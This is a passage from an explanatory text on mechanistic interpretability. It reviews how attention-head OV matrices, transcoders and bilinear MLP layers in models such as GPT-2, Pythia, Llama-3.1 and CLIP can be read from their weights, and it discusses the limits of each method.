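As in earlier work, they used effective embeddings. The exceptions were Llama-3.1 70B, where raw embeddings gave better results, and first-layer heads, which come before any MLP. For most relations they set k to 10, or to 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens often has several tokens for the same word. For copying they used a stricter k of 1, or 3 in the Llama-3.1 models. To look for suppression, they reversed the sign of the table and calculated the same score.

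Here is the calculation for five pairs, with made-up ranks:

| Source | Target | Rank of the target in the source's column | In the top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | Yes |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 2 | Yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 7 | Yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | 19 | No |
| England | London | 340 | No |

The relation score is 3/5, or 0.6. It would be 0.8 with k = 25 and 0.2 with k = 1. The score uses only ranks and does not measure how much the head raises any logit, so a head that writes very small vectors could still score 1.

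Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. The Pythia models have 32 country-capital pairs in which both names are single tokens, so a head needs only five correct capitals to pass. This is far above chance, because a random ranking of 50,000 tokens would put a given capital in the top 10 about once in 5,000 tries. But a head that "implements country to capital" can still fail on 27 of the 32 countries.

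The threshold was tested on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as the real OV matrices in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

This comparison was meant to rule out that the scores only reflect similar embeddings. A random matrix is a weak control because it scrambles the similarities between embeddings. A head that only copies would be a stronger control. When it attends to "France", it raises the logit of "France", and it may also raise that of "Paris" if the two tokens have similar vectors, much as head 10.7 lowers the logits of plurals and capitalised forms of the token it attends to. With k set to 10, such a head could be classified as mapping countries to capitals. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the heads that copy names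 were also classified as mapping countries to capitals, countries to languages and years to the following year. These heads may have several functions, but the comparison with random matrices can't show whether they do.

Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers, and many implemented more than one relation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The Llama-3.1 models divide their heads into groups that share key and value matrices, and heads in the same group often implemented the same relation.

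### Comparison with the heads' outputs

The relation score is static, since it comes from the weights and is the same for every prompt. To compare it with behaviour, Elhelo and Geva put each source token into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about France". They took each head's output at the position of "France", multiplied it by W_U, and checked whether "Paris" was among the top k tokens. The head's dynamic score is the share of pairs that passed this check.

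They measured this in two ways. In the version without context, they made the head give all of its attention to the source token. In the version with context, the head attended as it normally would. They then computed the correlation between static and dynamic scores across all the heads in the model. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Relation | Highest static score of any head | Correlation without context | Correlation with context |
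|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to first letter | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word to compound | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Word to homophone | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

In the version without context, 16 of the 19 relations tested in this model had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. This version fixes the attention, so it mainly tests whether an effective embedding is a good substitute for the vector that reaches the head after many layers, and for most relations it is.

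"Work to location", which maps "farmer" to "farm", has a low correlation in both versions, so context doesn't explain the low value. No head in the model scores above 0.10 on this relation, which suggests the test has little to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the highest score for homophones is even lower, yet their correlation is 0.85.

For "word to last letter", the correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head can attend elsewhere. Elhelo and Geva suggest that a head may switch its operation depending on the context. The OV matrix does not change, so the switch must come from where the head attends and from the vectors at those positions.

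*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* separates these two sources of change. It averages a head's attention between each pair of token types over a corpus, then splits the head's departure from this average into unusual attention and context-dependent changes in the vectors being moved. Early in training, replacing every head in three Pythia models with its average left the loss unchanged, but the averages stopped being sufficient around the time induction heads appeared. The averages come from running the model on text, so this is not weight-based evidence, but it suggests that a fixed table over tokens describes a model's heads less completely after training than early in training.

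A drop in correlation with context therefore shows that the OV table alone does not predict the head's output on those prompts, which rules out the claim that the head performs the operation on every input. The drop does not show that the table is wrong. The table still supports the claim that if the head attends fully to a source token, and the vector there resembles the token's effective embedding, the head will raise the target into the top k for a certain share of the pairs.

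A high correlation doesn't establish a claim about every input either, because it comes from four prompts. It measures whether heads with higher static scores tend to have higher dynamic scores, so it would be 1 even if every head's dynamic score were half its static score. For country to capital, only 5 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass the 15% threshold, so a few heads can strongly influence the correlation.

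Context matters more in some of the older models. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.45 for copying but only from 0.95 to 0.91 for country to capital. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation for noun to pronoun falls from 0.96 to 0.68.

Elhelo and Geva also checked whether scores from single-token words predict behaviour on words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for multi-token words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower, and in the other 11 it was at most 0.13 lower. The scores therefore predict behaviour about as well for multi-token words as for single-token words, though sometimes the correlation is weak for both. For copying in Pythia 6.9B with context, it was 0.34 for single-token words and 0.32 for multi-token words.

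### Removing the heads that the weights identify

To test whether the models use these heads, Elhelo and Geva gave them tasks that require a relation, such as completing "The capital of France is". They ranked the heads by static score and set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero at the last token of the prompt. They gradually increased the number of zeroed heads, up to 150 in most models and 250 in Llama-3.1 70B, and stopped early if accuracy reached zero.

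They used two baselines. In one, they removed the same number of random heads from outside the high-scoring set and averaged the results over five attempts. In the other, they removed the high-scoring heads but tested the model on control tasks that require different relations. The table gives the accuracy for each case:

| Model and task | Heads removed | Full model | Without high-scoring heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
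|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Pythia 12B, name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
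| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, word to first letter | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |

Removing the 75 heads from Pythia 12B destroys the model's ability to name capitals without harming its performance on the control tasks. These heads were selected by static scores computed from the weights alone. Only 31 heads in this model pass the 15% threshold for country to capital. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that each of the 75 heads maps countries to capitals or that removing only the 31 would have been enough.

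The random heads came from the whole model, while high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Choosing random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison, although the control tasks partly make up for this. Some control tasks were uninformative because they were too hard for the model. For past-tense verbs, Pythia 12B's control accuracy began at 0.03, so it could hardly fall.

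*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) discusses such floor effects and the need for matched controls. It also describes a programming error that can invalidate an ablation, which is zeroing a head's output too late. GPT-2's attention layer joins the outputs of all its heads and then multiplies them by one output matrix. To remove a head, a researcher has to zero its slice before this multiplication, because afterwards every number is a mixture of all the heads. The paper reports this error in existing code.

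The effects were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, though for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in either baseline. One exception is noun to pronoun in Llama-3.1 8B. Eight heads pass the threshold, the best scores 0.57, and the static scores correlate with the heads' outputs at 0.79 even with context, yet removing the 35 highest-ranked heads does not affect accuracy. The weights seem to correctly describe what these heads write, but the model can do the task without them.

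Other parts of the model may do the same job as a removed head. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. (2025) found that language models contain several small groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that the role of one head depends on which others are active. Elhelo and Geva removed heads only at the last token, so a removed head could still have passed on the relevant information at an earlier position.

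### Heads that circuit studies had not named

MAPS found all three name movers and both negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 Small. It also found heads with similar operations that earlier circuit studies had not identified. Elhelo and Geva report 25 of these in the main text, but an appendix lists 21 additional heads that copy names. Wang and colleagues had already identified 6 of the 21 as backup heads, which leaves 15 by that count. In GPT-2 Medium, MAPS found 46 further heads, 31 for copying names and 15 for capitals.

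These heads may matter for other tasks, and patching may have missed them because the John-and-Mary prompts test only one task. Or the weights may show an ability that the model seldom uses, as with the six backup heads.

Elhelo and Geva examined the heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified. When all attention was on the name, static and dynamic scores correlated at 0.94, so these heads copy a name if they attend to it. How much they attend to it depends on the prompt. Head 8.11 has a static score of 0.88, but its dynamic score is 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name. Its dynamic score rises to 0.92 on a prompt with examples of repeated names, such as "John->John".

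Head 8.11 therefore copies names on some prompts, which favours the view that one task was too narrow. But the dynamic score measures only what the head writes, and later layers may not use that output or may cancel it. Researchers could get better evidence from ordinary text by collecting passages in which the head gives a name more than 10% of its attention, the cutoff McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7. They could then remove the head's direct effect on the logits while holding the other heads fixed, so that no backup head could compensate.

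If removing the head made the model worse at predicting names, the head would have a role that the John-and-Mary prompts did not reveal. If the head hardly ever attended to names, or if removing it made no difference, the model would not be using the head's ability on that kind of text. To show that the model never uses it, researchers would need an upper bound on how much attention the head can give to a name.

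### Describing heads without a list of relations

Like the test for successor heads, the relation score detects only relations that someone has thought to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore also tried to describe heads without a list. They measured how much a head's OV matrix lengthens or shortens each token's vector:

‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

Here e_t is the embedding of token t. For each of the 30 tokens with the largest ratios, they listed the five tokens that the head raised most, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B mapped "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". A head in GPT-2 XL mapped words from science fiction to other words from the same fictional worlds.

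GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o for 80% of them about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the annotators could not see. These heads make up about 17% of the sample, so the true share of heads with a visible pattern is probably closer to 45% than to 62%.

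The table covers every token in the vocabulary, but each description is based on only the 30 tokens that the head affects most strongly, so it may not apply to the other 50,000.

### The QK half

MAPS analyzes only the OV circuit of a head, so it cannot predict when the head will attend to a country or a name. It can detect only relations between single tokens, so it misses idioms and operations that depend on position. It finds few relations in early layers, probably because the vectors in those layers do not yet correspond to output tokens. It also ignores the bias terms that attention layers add to the values and outputs.

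Treating each head as a separate unit may also be a limitation, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found weak evidence that computations are spread across heads in the query and key weights too.

Singular vectors can be used to analyze the QK circuit, as in Franco and Crovella's decomposition of attention scores. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that, under some conditions, these vectors come to align with the features the head compares. The number of features that align this way cannot exceed the head's dimension.

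In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the two halves in ten language models. They argue that information passes from one token to another only if the tokens match a pair of QK directions and the source token also matches a direction that the OV matrix reads. They found that words with more specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, tend to match the OV directions more strongly. This gives such words more influence on the words that attend to them.

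The directions come from the weights, but measuring how well a word matches them requires vectors from running the model. Cho and colleagues used 800 words in 16 categories for this. Their method therefore covers more of what a head does than MAPS does, but it depends on a sample of inputs.

### Heads in a vision model

Researchers can also read OV matrices in models that have no vocabulary of output tokens. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which training has adjusted so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* uses the text encoder as a dictionary for the attention heads of the image encoder:

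1. Split a head's OV matrix into 64 terms with the singular value decomposition, as Merullo and colleagues did in GPT-2 Small.
2. Project the directions that these terms read and write into the space that images and text share.
3. Encode a large list of concepts as text, and approximate each direction by a weighted sum of a few of them, using only positive weights.

The paper applied this to the last four of the 24 layers in one CLIP model, which have 16 heads each. One head's strongest term is close to a sum of phrases about red things, including "pink red" and "red telephone". Another head's top phrases include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

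An earlier method, TextSpan, runs CLIP on a large set of images, such as ImageNet, and describes each head as a whole, for example as a head for colours. Reading the weights avoids any bias from the choice of images and gives a separate description for each direction. It still depends on the list of concepts, because a direction for something not on the list will get the nearest available description.

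The algorithm also prefers concepts that resemble the ones it has already chosen. This makes the descriptions easier to read, but a coherent description is therefore not independent evidence that the direction represents a single concept. A direction's contribution to the result for a particular image also depends on attention and on how well the image's patches match what the head reads.

The best evidence that the directions matter is that strengthening or weakening selected ones in the weights, without retraining, made CLIP less sensitive to misleading cues in images and more accurate on classification tasks.

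## MLP layers read through transcoders and bilinear layers

The weights of an attention head multiply out into a table over the vocabulary, but those of an MLP layer do not. Leaving out biases, the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where σ is the layer's non-linear function. Without σ, the product W_out W_in would describe the layer on every input. With σ, the effect of a weight depends on what else is in the residual stream. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two features. Raising a from 0 to 1 changes nothing if b is 0, but raises the output by 1 if b is 1. The weight on a is the same in both cases.

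A single neuron is also often active for several unrelated concepts, so its weights may have no single meaning. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder for this reason, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned features. These features are easier to interpret, but each is usually a combination of very many neurons. To trace how one feature affects another through an MLP layer, a researcher would have to account for the non-linearity in each of those neurons.

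*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of a limit of patching. Suppose a patch on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer activates some feature after it. The patch doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without activating it.

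### The greater-than task, from patching and neurons

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already studied one MLP computation in detail. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. They built 10,000 such prompts from 120 nouns, leaving out years such as 1700 that the tokenizer stores as one token. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to later years minus the total probability it gave to the start year and earlier ones. The average score was 81.7% out of a possible 100%.

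To find the components responsible, they used path patching with a copy of each prompt whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 should then favour any year after 01. MLP layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. With further patching, they found heads in layers 5 to 9 that pass the start year to the MLP layers. Two of these, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the John-and-Mary circuit.

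When Hanna and colleagues gave the real prompt only to the circuit's paths and the 01 version to everything else, the score was still 72.7%. It fell to −36.6% when they swapped the inputs.

The logit lens suggested that the heads raised the logit of the start year itself, while MLP layers 9 and 10 raised the logits of the years after it. The heads' outputs also arranged the years in order, which seemed useful for comparing numbers, but the model may not rely on this arrangement. When Hanna and colleagues erased the information about the year that a linear method could extract from those outputs, the score fell only to 64.7%.

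They then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10. Most had almost no effect. For each of the others, they multiplied the neuron's output weights by W_U to see which years it promotes, then scaled the result by its activation for each start year. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because its activation only scales a fixed list of logits, while the correct cutoff moves with the start year. Adding together the contributions of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of greater-than.

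The circuit also worked outside the template, for example on price ranges. On some prompts, it produced the wrong answer. For example, after "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY is any two-digit number, the model used the same circuit and still favoured later years. These results come from running the model, and the neuron analysis does not explain why a given neuron is active for some years and not others.

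### Splitting a connection into two factors

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders to stand in for MLP layers, with 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream, which gives 24,576 in GPT-2 Small. Each transcoder computes

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and x is the input to the MLP layer. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z(x))

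The first term rewards matching the layer's output, and the second keeps most features inactive. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse match.

Each feature has an encoder vector e, a row of W_enc, which determines how active it is. It also has a decoder vector d, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Now take feature i in one layer and feature j in a later one. Before the ReLU, feature j's value is e_j · x plus a bias, and x is the sum of everything that earlier components have written. Feature i wrote z_i d_i, so its contribution to feature j is

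z_i · (e_j · d_i)

The activation z_i depends on the prompt, while the virtual weight e_j · d_i is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues call these the input-dependent and input-invariant factors. Sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer don't allow this split, because the slope from one to the other changes with the input.

The same idea extends through an attention head. If feature i is active at position s, and the head gives that position an attention weight of a_ts from position t, then the contribution to feature j at position t is

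a_ts · z_i · (e_j^T W_OV d_i)

The product in brackets comes only from weights. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weight from the run without explaining it, so this method describes the OV half of a head and leaves out the QK half. They also treat layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant estimated from the run.

Replacing d_i with each token's embedding gives W_E^T e_j, which lists how strongly every token in the vocabulary would directly activate the feature. For one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Eastern European surnames. Part of the question about surnames can therefore be answered from the weights, which show how strongly each kind of name pushes a later feature towards activation.

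### The greater-than task, from feature weights

Dunefsky and colleagues returned to MLP layer 10 with 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit value of YY. They selected the transcoder features whose activations varied most across the prompts, then traced their inputs through head 9.1.

On the prompts, layer-0 features for two-digit numbers made the largest contributions. A second ranking of layer-0 features used only the weight product e_j^T W_OV d_i and no prompts. Its top features again had two-digit numbers among their highest-scoring tokens, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

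Multiplying each feature's decoder vector by W_U shows which years' logits the feature raises. For the three features that varied most, these years come just after the years that activate the feature most strongly. This suggests a simple mechanism in which a few features each respond to a range of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow.

To compare features with neurons, they kept only the k most variable of each and set the rest to zero. When k was below 24, the features gave better answers than the neurons. The 24th feature raised the scores of all years about equally, and performance dropped sharply when they included it. The transcoder never quite matched the original layer's performance, but it achieved most of it with only a handful of features, whereas the layer needed many more neurons. This comparison may be unfair to the neurons, because it ranks them by how much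 their activations vary, whereas Hanna and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the answer.

The feature weights help explain what activates each unit, which the neuron study did not. This explanation still depends on activations, because patching had pointed to head 9.1 and the 100 prompts determined which features to examine. It fits the errors on "ended … and started" prompts, because a product that links a start year to later years doesn't depend on the words around the year. But the weights in this one path could not have been used to predict those errors, because other heads and MLP layers also feed layer 10, and any of them could have suppressed the features on such prompts.

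### Guessing a feature's role without seeing the text

A researcher who has seen the text that activates a feature can easily find connections that seem to explain the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore did nine blind case studies of randomly chosen features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They could use activations and anything computed from weights, but could not look at the tokens of any prompt. In seven of the studies they also avoided using the activations of layer-0 features, because those features usually stand for single tokens and their activations would reveal much of the text.

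In the study of feature 355, one of the two without this extra restriction, the strongest contributions at the current token came from layer-0 features for semicolons. The strongest contributions at the previous token came from a feature for years such as 1973, and those from further back came from features for surnames and an opening bracket. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

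The researchers graded five of their own nine guesses as right, two as mostly right and two as wrong. One of the five correct guesses was that the feature was largely uninterpretable. One wrong guess was that a feature was specific to biology, when it responded to scientific subjects in general. The other was that a feature responded to phrases like "with a total estimated", which matched many of the strongest examples, but the weaker ones looked quite different.

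The prompts in these studies came from the few, out of 12,800, that activated a feature above a high threshold. The results are good evidence that weights and activations together can identify what activates a feature most strongly, but they provide much less evidence about ordinary text, where most activations are weaker.

### The threshold

The product e_j · d_i is the same for every input, but its effect on feature j depends on the input. Suppose the product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, so it contributes 2 to feature j. If the bias and the rest of the residual stream contribute −1, feature j has an activation of 1. If they contribute −3, the ReLU sets feature j to zero and feature i's contribution has no effect.

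Dunefsky and colleagues derive their formula on the assumption that the later feature is active. This is easy to check for a particular prompt but hard to establish for all prompts, because the later feature's activation also depends on every earlier head, every other feature and the token's own embedding. A large product therefore supports the claim that feature i pushes feature j towards activation whenever i is active. It doesn't show that the push is ever enough to activate j, or that the two features are ever active together, so some researchers weight such products by how often both are active.

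### How closely a transcoder matches its MLP

A transcoder's weights describe the transcoder, which is only a substitute for the MLP layer, so they may not fully explain what the original model does. In one of the blind case studies, feature 235 responds to "caught" as a participle. Its activation in the original model was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the values became 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the difference disappeared, so tracing connections between the transcoders could not fully explain how the original model distinguished the two uses. The citation feature still responded to citations after the same replacement, but its activation on one of them fell from about 12.5 to 4.9.

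Average measurements look much better. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, patched transcoders into models with up to 2 billion parameters and measured the increase in loss. In Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders raised the loss by 1.23% with 32 active features and 1.46% with 64, slightly more than sparse autoencoders did. They then added a skip connection, a matrix that maps the input directly to the output, so the features only need to represent what a linear map misses. Transcoders with skip connections raised the loss by 0.43% to 1.00% across four models. The extra matrix also needs interpretation, which they left for later work.

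Other recent measurements depend on the metric. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers gave the same most likely token as the original in 98.7% of cases on the study's own prompts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that its transcoders, and similar replacements for attention layers, explained more than 60% of the variance in each layer's output, so up to 40% could be unexplained in the worst layer.

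A transcoder can also match an MLP layer's outputs without matching its computation. Suppose two features always occur together in the training text and the MLP layer uses only the first. A transcoder that used the second would give the same outputs on that text, but its encoder weights would be wrong, and it would fail on any text where only one of the features occurred. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a check for errors of this general kind. Researchers can replace one MLP layer with its transcoder, replace all of them while feeding each transcoder the original model's activations, or replace all of them and let the errors build up. Transcoders that exactly copied each layer's computation would give similar results in all three tests.

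Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the MLP layer's computation with the transcoder's more directly, using their Jacobians. A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction.

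Nearly all of this similarity came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. Neuron features alone reached the same similarity as the full transcoder, 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features were a minority of the features but accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activity.

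Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 13.7% of feature activity. About half of the matched features were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. If a feature appears in only one of two training runs, its virtual weights may reflect the training run more than the model.

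Transcoders find concepts that single neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But they are unsure whether the original model really represents all such concepts. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes to the input, and they did not test GPT-2 Small, so we can't use the results to judge how accurate the greater-than features are. The results are still a reason to check any new transcoder's encoder weights against the original layer before relying on them.

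### Bilinear layers and their exact expansion

Transcoders also depend on the text used to train them. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) objected that they bypass the MLP layer, and that it was still unclear how such learned features behave on unfamiliar inputs. It proposed changing the layer instead, so that the layer's own weights could be interpreted.

Many modern MLP layers are gated, which means that they multiply two linear functions of the input together, after passing one of them through a non-linear function. A bilinear layer leaves out the non-linear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write neuron a's activation as

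(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = x^T (w_a v_a^T) x

To see what the layer writes in some output direction u, let c_a be the amount that neuron a contributes to u per unit of activation. The total is then

sum over a of c_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = x^T Q x, with Q = sum over a of c_a w_a v_a^T

Each entry of Q shows how a pair of input dimensions jointly affects u. As with the scores between identical tokens in head 1.5, only the symmetric part of Q matters. Its eigenvectors p_k are at right angles to one another, and with λ_k for their eigenvalues,

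x^T Q x = sum over k of λ_k (p_k · x)²

This equation holds for every input vector. There is no threshold, and the eigenvectors do not interact. Dropping the terms with small eigenvalues changes the output by at most λ‖x‖², where λ is the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues.

A neuron that multiplies two input numbers, x_1 and x_2, shows how to interpret the terms. Its matrix has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and the expansion is

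x_1 x_2 = ¼(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(x_1 − x_2)²

If only one input is present, the two terms cancel. If both equal 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the neuron acts like an AND gate. The neuron also outputs 1 when both inputs equal −1, because squaring removes the sign. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue therefore responds equally to a pattern and to its negative.

### Image classifiers and attacks built from weights

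Pearce and colleagues first applied this to small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had one bilinear layer, and the output direction for each digit came from the unembedding matrix, so choosing it required no data. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom section. Most of the 512 eigenvalues were close to zero. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

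The patterns were fairly stable, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 for the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks of the same size. They were more stable than the transcoder features that did not recur between training runs, although recognising digits is a much simpler task.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge to work out how an image classifier assigned its labels. The rule was to answer "True" for images similar to a particular image of a 1 or to its negative. They trained a bilinear network on the task, and its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target pattern. The negative image also counted because the eigenvector's term is squared. Earlier researchers had used several methods and the dataset to solve the original challenge, but comparing the two approaches is not entirely fair,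 because the eigenvector method doesn't work on the original network.

The strongest test of whether the weights predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs was an attack. Pearce and colleagues used only the weights to construct a pattern that, when added to any image, should make the network see a chosen digit:

1. They took the ten eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues.
2. They calculated a mask that has a dot product of 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set.
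3. They added this mask to the test images and measured how often the network chose the target digit.

Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy far more than randomly scrambled versions of the same masks and pushed the errors towards 3, although they didn't look like a 3. The masks worked even though training with random noise had made the network more robust.

In a network trained without noise, the eigenvectors also put large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. A mask that changed only edge pixels, which were active in fewer than 1% of images, caused errors. Testing on ordinary digits would probably not reveal this weakness, because those pixels are nearly always blank. The weights supported a prediction about inputs outside the training distribution, and running the network confirmed it.

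### Bilinear language models

For a middle layer of a language model, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders, because the unembedding matrix doesn't supply the relevant ones there. This brings back some dependence on data, since the feature directions are learned, but how the layer combines them can still be computed exactly from its weights.

One example is from a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and raises the logits of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that favour negative words such as "bad", and neither kind has much effect by itself.

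The matrix Q for this feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like those of the two-input AND gate. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the two activations unequal. Where the feature was active, the two eigenvector terms together had a correlation of 0.66 with its actual activation.

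Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested output features more widely in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. These figures again exclude inputs where the feature is inactive, for which correlations were generally lower. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so an approximation with a high correlation can still give the wrong activation.

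The result depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two autoencoders with similar reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, can therefore give very different impressions of how simple the same layer is.

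### What the change of architecture costs

At small scale, bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current models. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on the same amount of text and measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model matched the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

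An existing model with SwiGLU layers can also be converted to use bilinear layers. SwiGLU's non-linear function is z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes the linear function z/2 when β is 0. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training, then continued training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training without the conversion. They tried only one schedule for lowering β and expected a better one to reduce the gap.

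The eigenvectors of a converted model describe that model exactly, but they don't show what the original TinyLlama computes. This limitation is acceptable if people go on to use the converted model, but conversion doesn't help explain a model that someone else has already trained and deployed.

### Reading gated neurons in standard models

The algebra of bilinear layers also helps with gated neurons as they are. Such a neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_up, and its activation is σ(w_gate · x)(w_up · x). When w_gate · x is large and positive, SwiGLU's σ changes it very little, so the activation is approximately

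(w_gate · x)(w_up · x) = ¼((w_gate + w_up) · x)² − ¼((w_gate − w_up) · x)²

A strong positive activation therefore requires an input along w_gate + w_up, and a strong negative one requires an input along w_gate − w_up. When w_gate · x is large and negative, σ brings the activation close to zero, so a gated neuron, unlike a bilinear one, does not respond to the exact negative of a pattern.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used these two directions to treat each neuron as a pair of features, one for positive and one for negative activations. They kept only the 50 or so most active features in each layer and trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output. The resulting models matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the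 model's predictions.

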